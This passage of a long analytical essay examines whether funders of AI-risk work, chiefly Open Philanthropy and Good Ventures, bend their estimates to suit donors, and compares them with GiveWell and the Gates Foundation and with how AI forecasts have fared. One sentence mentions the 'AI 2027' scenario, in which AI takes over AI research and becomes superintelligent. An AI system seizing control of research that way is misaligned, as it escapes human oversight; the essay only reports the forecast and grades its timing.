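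Habryka also expected Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates to be systematically worse wherever Good Ventures had strong views connected with its reputation. He argued that staff have to stay "in-sync" with the donors, and that long disagreements tend to pull people and organisations apart. If he is right, staff would conform much as Prendergast's employees do, but their motive would be to protect the working relationship on which nearly all their grants depend.

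Habryka had estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka accepted that the share might be much lower in AI policy, but offered to bet that it was above 90% for the organisation as a whole. When Muehlhauser pointed to a fund with other contributors, Habryka estimated that it accounted for about $10 million a year after dividing up the credit, compared with roughly $600 million from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser chose not to spend more time on the argument.

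He also said that staff often disagree about which grants to recommend and have never decided by majority vote. This is some evidence against Habryka's theory, because people who wrote whatever the donors wanted would have less to argue about. But staff could argue freely about most grants and still keep quiet about the few that the donors feel strongly about. Neither man gave an example of a distorted estimate. Unlike Habryka, Muehlhauser could see the estimates, but he was also defending his colleagues' work and his own.

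Counting how often the donors accept their staff's advice would miss proposals that the staff never investigate because they expect a refusal. Suppose the staff know of 100 excellent proposals, expect the donors to refuse ten, and investigate only the other 90. If the donors approve all 90, they and the staff will appear to agree completely, but nobody will have estimated the value of the ten. Berger said in 2024 that staff would apply a higher bar to grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. He had also written that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, so that some decisions staff had recently made alone would now reflect the couple's input. A reader asked him for concrete examples and reported three months later that he had received no answer.

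If Habryka is right, the estimates most likely to be biased are those for projects that might embarrass the donors. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe seems less likely to be biased, because Tuna, at least, relied on her colleagues to form her view of AI and had no prior figure for them to match. Pleasing her was probably not an important reason for staff to lean towards a high figure, though they have other reasons to do so.

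### Researchers who feared for their funding

People further from the donor know less about what he thinks, so they may be more cautious than necessary. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers close to the effective altruism movement, published "Democratising Risk", a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. Jones and Klemperer explain in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy* that the pair objected to "techno-utopian" thinking in the field and to the movement's reliance on billionaires.

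Cremer described the paper's reception in a post published alongside it. The public text was version 28, and more than twenty people had reviewed it. She and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were expected to be sceptical. She wrote that the two of them had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some reviewers argued carefully and improved it. Others questioned the pair's motives, and some tried to stop publication. According to Cremer, senior scholars told her and Kemp privately that they would lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central figures.

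Her concern was that people lower in the hierarchy, with influence over junior researchers' jobs and grants, acted as if the funder would punish dissent. She did not say that Open Philanthropy had threatened anyone. She wrote that she did not know whether the scholars' fears were justified, and later added that the scholars had given no convincing reasons for them and that her own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. This restraint makes her more credible, since a more damaging story would have helped her argument. But she kept the scholars' names private, so nobody can ask them for their side, and some may simply have thought the paper was weak.

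Other insiders thought the fears were unwarranted. One was a commenter who had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had heard many private conversations among its leaders and large funders. He admitted, though, that he had seen important people give weak answers to good criticism. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to help find money for in-depth critical work.

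A funder can have this chilling effect without retaliating. Suppose a researcher's institute depends on a $200,000 grant, and she thinks a critical paper has a 10% chance of losing it. The expected cost of publishing is $20,000, which may be far more than she gains from the paper. If she decides not to publish, the funder never finds out. So a donor who sincerely wants accurate estimates has to persuade people that disagreement is safe. An offer like MacAskill's does this better than a private willingness to listen.

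It is hard to measure how many critics stay silent. Cremer said many people had thanked her privately for publishing what they would not dare to write. One researcher at a prominent effective altruism organisation considered the movement unusually open to criticism. Critics replied that he was badly placed to judge, because his own views were close to the orthodoxy, and that a chilling effect leaves few examples. The second point is fair, but it could also be used to defend a claim that has no evidence. An anonymous survey could test for a chilling effect by asking researchers whether they had withheld an argument about AI risk, whether it suggested the risk was higher or lower, and whom they were afraid of.

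In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the wider community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their view, these activities both produce claims about AI and recruit people who already care about it. A student may join a reading group, choose a career on the community's advice and later judge research by standards she learned there. Funders pay for much of this, then rely on the resulting forecasts and research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

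Ahmed openly criticizes the field. The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents her view that the community sustains itself by continually recreating its own sense of urgency. Her research describes how shared beliefs might go unchallenged, but does not measure how wrong they are. It also mostly leaves out parallel communities, including researchers who focus on AI's present-day harms. Any field trains newcomers in its own methods, so without a comparison it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed.

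### Grantees who disagree

The best answer to these complaints is that Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Forecasting Research Institute after seeing its superforecasters' low estimates, and published Thorstad's even lower estimate. Thorstad has kept arguing that people overestimate existential risk. Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* introduces him as an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University and an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute. His university post lets him criticise these funders more easily than a researcher living on short grants could.

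AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has helped fund, is a more disputed case. It surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected the group's funding had influenced its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected that many questions started from the perspective of existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at every task.

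Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. Her piece is better evidence than her assurance about her colleagues because anyone can read it. It shows that a grantee can set out the other side in public, though not that she is persuaded by it. Dietterich's complaint does not depend on who paid for the survey. Readers can check it against the questionnaire, and a group with no ties to the movement could have made the same mistake.

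Muehlhauser answered doubts about independence by posting a colleague's list of examples of staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. The list mistakenly included journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected it. Even the corrected list shows little about pressure to confirm the cause, because criticism of AI companies usually supports the case for AI safety grants. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy works with people who are highly critical of it. He thought criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz was riskier, but presented this as his best guess, not as something he had seen happen.

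### Shares in AI companies and new donors

Moskovitz's early stake in Anthropic would be worth billions of dollars today. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report on the company's stock-market listing that November, the largest ever. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the shares to a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name, so that they would not personally profit from a sale.

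The transfer removes most of the couple's personal motive to see Anthropic grow, but the charitable motive remains if the nonprofit can sell the shares and fund causes they support. Moskovitz nevertheless told the newspaper that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down". People usually deserve some extra trust when they speak against the value of their own investments, but this statement also protects his reputation for caring about safety, so it is not entirely against his interest.

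There are also personal ties to AI companies. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, and Stan reports that the OpenAI Foundation hired Berger's colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on AI for disease prevention. Asked about the relationship with Anthropic, Berger said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Staff who have friends at these companies, or hope to work there, might be reluctant to conclude that the companies endanger everyone. They might also be reluctant to conclude that there is nothing to worry about, since many people joined Anthropic because they were worried.

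Moskovitz hoped that other donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him. He wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of alternative funders, not from formal control, and that he was willing to leave the board. Habryka doubted that new money would be enough. He expected staff to keep Good Ventures' priorities in mind even when advising other donors, and thought a large new donor should set up a separate organisation. Readers had suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but colleagues convinced him that the public would still hold him responsible. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting the controversial district attorney Chesa Boudin because Good Ventures had made an unrelated grant to a group that later backed Boudin.

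The new donors will bring pressures of their own. Stan cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Stan warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just when scrutiny mattered more. He would be right if the shares fell after a serious accident, but if they fell because progress had stalled, the need for scrutiny might fall too.

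The estimates that suit Moskovitz may not suit donors whose wealth comes from AI. These donors have reason to believe that AI will be powerful, and perhaps that careful companies can make it safe. A grantmaker that advises both them and Moskovitz has less reason to please either. But if they all expect AI to be powerful soon, adding donors will not help staff question that belief.

### Political attacks

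In September 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes these attacks as a way to discredit broader worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation. The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public, since 63% of Americans in a Politico poll thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

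Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists used political committees, philanthropic organisations and research nonprofits to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. Even if that were entirely true, it would show that the funders had acted on their estimate of the danger, not that the estimate was wrong, since a donor who sincerely believed the risk was high would probably pay for advocacy too.

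In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting such accusations for their own reasons. He grants that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. That scepticism should apply to both sides, since a company that wants to avoid regulation has as much reason to call the danger imaginary as an AI safety group has to call it urgent.

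Several people have distanced themselves from the movement without having to lower any estimate of AI risk. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now denies any link to the movement, although many consider him a key figure in its early days. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Berger told Smith, shortly before the September attacks, that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", but he defended its underlying goal.

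Moskovitz had more reason than most to keep quiet. He is one of the country's biggest Democratic donors, and in 2024 he wrote that he was anxious about retribution for his political work. Yet in November 2026, two months after the attacks began, he called for a slowdown. This fits his own account that he accepts the pain where his conviction is strong. It would also make sense if he had come to see any retreat as surrender to his opponents, and his public statements don't show which explanation is right.

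The attacks may change what funders publish more than what they believe. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz declined to explain particular decisions because every extra detail gave critics something to attack, and said he would choose to be "less legible instead". Those critics were mostly people who shared his goals. Now that senior officials are attacking the movement too, a funder has a stronger reason than in 2023 to keep private a critique with a near-zero estimate of the danger, even if the funder wanted the critique and acts on it.

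## Foundations whose programmes could be measured

An AI funder may be right to ignore a low estimate of the danger, because nobody can measure how much its grants reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In global health and education, evaluators can count how many people used a product or finished school, so funders sometimes receive bad news that is hard to dispute, and outsiders can see how they respond.

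### GiveWell and its critics

In September 2022, the same month the Future Fund announced its AI prizes, GiveWell invited the public to criticise its estimates of how much good charities do per dollar. Arjmand's *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest* (2022) reports that 49 people or teams entered. GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000 and eight honourable mentions of $5,000, and gave the other 39 entrants $500 each. It also paid $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a competing research group, for the critique that inspired the contest.

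In that critique, three of the institute's researchers argued that the long-term benefits of deworming children fade, whereas GiveWell had treated them as constant. When GiveWell announced the winners in December, it was still revising its model and expected the change to cut its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, which it thought would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It expected a winning essay on chlorinated drinking water to change another estimate by 5% to 10%. Overall, the entries might lead GiveWell to move money between programmes, but probably not to add or remove a recommended charity.

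Open Philanthropy's contest produced no such figures. GiveWell could supply them because it has a spreadsheet for each programme, so staff can change one assumption and see how the total changes. But the figures were predictions by the organisation being criticised, and they concerned programmes, not causes. One commenter, Kevin Lacker, had hoped for deeper questions, such as whether economic growth helps poor countries more than health charities do. Another replied that this was a question about causes, and that $20,000 was too little to pay for a convincing answer.

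In 2023 GiveWell's staff tried to find fault with their four top charities, an exercise called red teaming. They found four mistakes and ten subjects that needed more work. They predicted that fixing these would lead to $5 million to $40 million of new grants in 2024 and prevent a similar amount of other grants. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that the exercise led to about $37 million of new grants and prevented about $20 million, in a year when grants totalled about $340 million.

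Most of this came from comparing several sources of disease data where staff had previously relied on one. For example, GiveWell found that its usual source greatly understated malaria in Chad, and it directed more than $29 million there. Another large correction did not change any funding. Staff had assumed that 5% to 10% of young children would have mosquito nets without the campaigns GiveWell funds, and they raised this estimate to between 25% and 30%. That made the campaigns look 20% to 25% less cost-effective, but presumably still good enough to fund.

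These figures are rough because they rely on GiveWell staff's own judgement of which grants they would otherwise have made. Still, the staff predicted how much money the criticism would redirect and later published their estimate of how much it had.

### Chlorine dispensers

GiveWell began formal reviews of individual past grants only in 2025. Its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) estimates that a $17 million grant for vaccination payments in Nigeria prevented about 7,900 deaths, when staff had expected 4,300. It also estimates that the first two years of a grant for vitamin A supplements would prevent about 450 deaths, when staff had expected 2,200. Staff calculated these figures from the number of children reached and data on disease, without counting deaths directly, so even here the results depend on a model.

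A later review found a much more basic error. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended about $65 million for Evidence Action, a charity that tests and expands promising programmes. The money was for chlorine dispensers that let people treat their drinking water at village water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell's *Lookback* reports that Evidence Action installed as many dispensers as planned, and that its own monitoring showed people using them about as much as expected. In March 2024, however, researchers who had independently studied water treatment in Kenya reported much lower use.

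The comparison was imperfect, because the studies covered different villages and some of the data dated from the COVID pandemic. Evidence Action ran another survey in Kenya, and GiveWell paid for independent ones in Uganda and Malawi. In September 2025, before the independent results arrived, GiveWell provisionally lowered its estimate of the number of users by about 20%. The results were far worse than that, and GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, recorded in February 2026, reports that about 2 million people were using the dispensers, not 5 million. GiveWell decided not to renew its support in Uganda and Malawi, about two years after the first warning. It had already decided to stop in Kenya, mainly because it had less money than expected and so had raised its threshold for all grants. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and cutting it back in the other two countries.

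Evidence Action's staff had tested the water by matching its colour to a wheel, and GiveWell suspects they read the colours too favourably. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), programme director Julie Faller said staff had also departed from the rules for choosing households. She thought three or four biases had compounded one another. Four errors that each inflate a count by 25% would together make it 2.4 times too high, which would explain nearly all of the gap between 2 million and 5 million.

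Estimates of AI risk can go wrong in the same way. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to get 5.1%. If each was a tenth too high, the correct answer would be 2.9%, and if each was a tenth too low, it would be 9.6%. GiveWell could find its error by sending independent surveyors to the villages, but nobody can check Carlsmith's later premises that way.

The prize-winning essay on water had criticised this programme three years earlier. It questioned how many deaths chlorine prevents, what the work would cost and how GiveWell had modelled other funders' behaviour. GiveWell's summary of the essay doesn't mention the number of people using the dispensers, where the largest error turned out to be. Critics who work from a funder's published analysis can find faults in its reasoning, but they will often miss false data. This also limits what GiveWell can gain from AI critics, which it has begun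 to test (GiveWell, *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2026).

GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said in the webinar that, as far as he knew, systematic reviews of this kind were "extremely rare" among grantmakers. He has an interest in making GiveWell look unusual. But if he is right, the best-documented cases come from funders who are unusually willing to do such reviews, and a typical foundation probably revises its views less often.

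### No Lean Season

Evidence Action had already ended another programme, No Lean Season, after disappointing evidence. The programme offered farm workers in Bangladesh small, interest-free loans to travel for work when there was little at home. Two of three early trials found that such help increased migration and income. GiveWell named the programme a top charity in November 2017, and Good Ventures gave it $11.5 million on that recommendation, after about $3 million in earlier grants.

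Evidence Action had promised to keep testing its programmes as they grew. Karen Levy, who worked there, told WJCT News (2019) that if a programme was not having an impact, "then we'll shut it down". In 2017 Evidence Action offered loans to 158,155 households, nearly ten times as many as the year before, and took part in a large trial. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* reports that the trial found no evidence that the loans had increased migration.

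Anyone defending the programme could plausibly have blamed the poor results on the severe flooding, or argued that the people who offered the loans might have favoured workers who would have travelled anyway. The researchers thought the second explanation most likely, and Evidence Action might have been able to fix that problem. GiveWell took both explanations seriously but still halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness. It removed No Lean Season from its list in 2018, within months of hearing the results.

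The trial was only part of the reason the programme closed. In *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, Evidence Action explains that it stopped raising money for the programme in November 2018 but changed the design and began another large trial. In February 2019 it heard allegations that its local partner was involved in bribery. An investigation could not corroborate them, but the partner did not fully cooperate, and Evidence Action had already ended the relationship. It closed the programme that June because finding a new partner would take too much time and money after such a poor result. With a reliable partner, it would probably have waited for the new trial's results.

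Evidence Action lost relatively little by admitting failure. GiveWell said that Evidence Action's openness had increased its confidence in the organisation. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* explains that leftover money from GiveWell's donors would go to Evidence Action's deworming programme. GiveWell planned to offset this by recommending a smaller Good Ventures grant for deworming, so the money effectively returned to the common pool.

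### The Gates Foundation's teachers and farmers

In the 2009–10 school year, the Gates Foundation began helping three American school districts and four charter school organisations measure how well their teachers taught. The schools were supposed to use the results to decide on training, pay and dismissals. *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) puts total spending at $597 million, of which the foundation paid $237 million. The foundation also paid the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the programme.

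RAND's *Interim Findings on Teacher Reform Effort Show Small Positive Impact* (2016) reported few significant effects on students but signs of improvement in the latest year, which a foundation that wanted to continue could have cited. Gates announced in a speech the following year (*Council of the Great City Schools*, 2017) that his foundation would no longer invest directly in new initiatives based on teacher evaluation. The final report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), came out eight months later and concluded that the programme had not achieved its goals for students' achievement or graduation.

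The evaluation probably contributed to the decision, since *An Expensive Experiment* (Will, 2018) reports that preliminary results had already been disappointing. Bill Gates did not mention the evaluation in his speech. He praised teacher evaluation systems in several cities and said they were only one of the things that help students. Anyone who heard only the speech could have missed that the programme had failed.

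The economist-style comparison with similar schools had a weakness, because many of those schools were adopting new teacher evaluations too.

The evaluators could therefore measure only what the foundation's programme added to those reforms. Jay Greene, an education researcher, did not think this excused the results. In *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, published in Education Next, he argued that the results ranged from null to negative and that the programme's full cost, including staff time, exceeded $1 billion.

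The foundation kept funding education. In the same speech, Gates promised about $1.7 billion for American public schools over five years, mostly for new curricula and networks of schools. The foundation had made a similar change once before, when it moved away from creating small high schools after deciding their overall impact was limited.

The Gates Foundation was slower to give up on AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which it helped to found in 2006. AGRA promotes commercial seeds and fertiliser to small farmers. The foundation and other donors commissioned the *PIATA Final Evaluation Report* (Blair, Kimbugwe and colleagues, 2021) to evaluate AGRA's latest five-year strategy. Chakamba (2022) quotes the report's conclusion that AGRA "did not meet its headline goal" of raising incomes and food security for 9 million farmers, although it had improved the business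 environment for them.

U.S. Right to Know's *Gates Foundation agriculture project in Africa flunks its own review* reports that AGRA called this "an expected outcome". By then AGRA had raised more than $1 billion, two thirds of it from the Gates Foundation. It later adopted a $550 million plan for 2023–27, which Global Issues' *AGRA Gets Make-Up, Not Make-Over* (2022) criticised as more of the same. A letter from faith leaders, SAFCEI (2025), says the foundation gave AGRA another $200 million despite the evaluation.

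These accounts come from AGRA's opponents, and continuing to fund it may have been reasonable. The evaluators found mixed results and thought low spending per farmer might be one cause, which a donor could take as a reason to spend more. The foundation also kept measuring results, and published Turianky and Froeling's *AGRA Village-Based Advisors Evaluation* (2025).

| Programme | Money committed | Time taken to change course | Where the money went |
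|---|---|---|---|
| No Lean Season | About $14 million from Good Ventures | Months from the trial results to the end of fundraising | Leftover funds to deworming |
| Chlorine dispensers | About $65 million | About two years from the first warning | Other global health programmes |
| Teacher evaluation | $237 million from the Gates Foundation | About eight years from the start | Other school programmes |
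| AGRA | About two thirds of $1 billion from the Gates Foundation | No exit after a critical evaluation in 2021 | Reportedly another $200 million to AGRA |

### Why some funders changed course

Every funder that changed course had results that someone outside the programme could check. AGRA's donors also had an outside evaluation but did not change course, so measurement was not enough. It may have mattered that the school districts existed before the Gates Foundation's programme and could survive without it, whereas AGRA depended on the foundation for most of its money. Coefficient Giving has a similar relationship with some AI safety groups that its staff helped to found.

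GiveWell could also compare programmes easily, because it expresses the value of each as a multiple of giving people cash. In its September 2025 review, it lowered its estimate for the dispenser grant from 7 times to 5 times as good as cash. Its threshold for new grants was then about 10 times, so readers could see that a similar grant would no longer qualify. The threshold had been lower in 2022, so the original grant had not broken GiveWell's rule.

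Organisations probably also found it easier to drop a programme when the public did not closely identify them with it. GiveWell is known for comparing charities, so dropping one can improve its reputation. Evidence Action ran No Lean Season as part of a portfolio of experiments, some of which it expected to fail. However, a strong public commitment does not always prevent an exit. The Gates Foundation had spent at least $700 million on its wider work on teacher quality, which Bill Gates had promoted himself.

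These are only a few cases, and two of them involve the same charity and the same evaluator. They also leave out foundations that never measured their programmes, and those foundations may be the least willing to change. So the cases show that funders can act on bad news, but not how often they do.

### Dropping a programme or a cause

None of these funders left its cause. GiveWell moved money between ways of helping the world's poorest people, and the Gates Foundation moved money between ways of improving American schools. Their evaluations gave them little basis for choosing a different cause. RAND compared schools in the programme with other schools, so the foundation could not learn from a disappointing result whether vaccines would have been a better use of its money than education.

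AI funders can follow these examples most easily when they choose between projects. They could pay an independent team to check whether a safety method works outside the laboratory that invented it, much as GiveWell now pays for outside surveys of its safe water grants. They could also find out whether people who complete a training programme go on to do useful safety research.

The conditions are much worse for the choice of AI as a cause. No evaluator can supply a result like RAND's. Coefficient Giving could readily move the money to other causes, but it needs the disputed estimates to compare them with AI. However, its public tie to AI is weaker than Tallinn's, and it has more alternatives than he does.

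Even a clear failure within AI safety might not count against the cause. If independent tests showed that a promising safety method did not work, a funder should stop paying for it but might also conclude that AI was more dangerous than the funder had thought.

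## How the estimates have fared against events

We cannot yet check funders' estimates of the danger from AI against events, but we can check their forecasts of how fast AI would advance. Fast progress strengthens the case for spending on AI risk soon, so if pressure to confirm their cause had inflated the funders' estimates, we would expect them to have forecast faster progress than occurred. There is little sign that they did, although the longest-range forecasts cannot be checked yet.

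### What the funders predicted

In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He would count AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a world-changing technology, or most of the jobs people held in 2016 at about the same cost. He would also count surveillance, weapons or other AI technology that drove a change as large as the industrial revolution. None of this had happened by December 2026, just past the halfway point. Neither outcome would refute a forecast of "at least 10%", so the best check for now is whether people with ten more years of evidence give a lower figure, and the later forecasts described here are higher.

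In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that transformative AI had a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and her median date was about 2050. Her method, known as Bio Anchors, started with guesses about how much computing power it would take to train such a system, based for example on the human brain or on all of animal evolution. She then estimated when developers would have that much computing power, allowing for better algorithms.

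Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Ajeya Cotra came close in predicting how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, effective computing power grew 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 times. At the faster rate, a trillionfold increase takes about 12 years instead of about 22.

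Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition but assumed slower progress than it found, because she thought narrow tests exaggerated the pace. An analyst who wanted AI to look urgent could have kept the faster figure.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. It bases this on other forecasts, which now mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s among people who follow the subject closely. In spring 2026 a broader group, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. That is close to Cotra's 2020 forecast, though the panel used a different definition, so the two dates are only roughly comparable. Her growth rates were clearly too low, but it is too early to tell whether her date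 was too late.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimated chance of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress, but she had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative and now thought that training AI on short tasks might be enough. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she had made about five separate changes that shortened her timelines, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter could not show that social pressure caused these changes, but a model with so many adjustable parts lets its author reach whatever date her colleagues have come to find reasonable.

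The Future Fund's estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043 is also unresolved. The expert panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by 2100 and a 25% chance that, if it did, it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance by 2039, and the same method gives 40% by 2050. These figures imply about a 25% chance by the start of 2043, so the Fund's estimate looks, if anything, slightly low.

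### The 2022 tournament

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
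|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Better language models drove all four results, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, they would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

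The experts' advantage did not extend to other technologies. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on the cost of clean hydrogen. Specialists may simply expect a lot from the technology they know best, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate in AI.

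Participants who worried more about long-term risks were about as accurate as the rest. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of several long-term risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The accuracy scores covered climate and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so there could still be a link on the AI questions alone. These results don't support a funder's claim that good forecasters share its fears, or a critic's claim that they don't.

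One of the funder's advisers did well on a similar test. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had discussed AI timelines most with three close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and acknowledged the risk of relying on them too heavily. In 2021 Steinhardt paid for forecasts of AI's scores on the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best system scored 50%. Steinhardt also made his own forecasts for the following year, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023). One was slightly too high and the other slightly too low, and he ranked himself above both the tournament's experts and its superforecasters. He was grading himself on only two questions, but he had published his numbers and reasoning in advance.

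### Worried forecasters on shorter questions

The tournament's superforecasters were mostly unworried about AI, so their errors cannot show whether worry inflates forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest forecasting survey whose 421 participants were mostly worried. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

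Around the end of 2024, survey respondents forecast how AI would score on five tests by the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected far more advanced AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the respondents did not systematically exaggerate the speed of AI progress.

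They did overestimate how much other people cared, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. Karger and colleagues found a related error in the 2022 tournament, where the people most worried about AI expected others' long-range risk forecasts to be higher than they were. People who spend their time among worried colleagues may overestimate how widely others share the worry, even if they judge the technology well.

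Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's survey, now works at METR and posts her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 her median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The best measured result was about five hours at the time, and a new model reached about 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

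In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. METR used new and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her January forecast now looks close and her correction looks too large. A forecaster embarrassed by several underestimates may start to overestimate.

On other tasks, AI has outpaced her January forecasts. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten of them in August, and she judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, though none had organised a wedding from start to finish. When she made the forecasts, people whose views she respects had told her the forecasts were probably too bullish.

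Some forecasts from the same community have predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. Its authors include Eli Lifland, whose own estimate of the risk Carlsmith assessed had been 30%. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, events were running somewhat behind the scenario, and at that pace the transition to superintelligence would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

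Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. Redwood depends on grants for AI safety, so it might have welcomed a forecast of very fast progress, but it published the low figure.

### Pressure to look respectable

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy expected AI too late and rated the danger too low, and that these mistaken views controlled its funding. His main examples were Cotra's median arrival date of 2050 and Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the danger. In his view, the organisation tried to look daring while keeping its opinions too moderate. If he is right, the pressure on its estimates of risk pushed them down.

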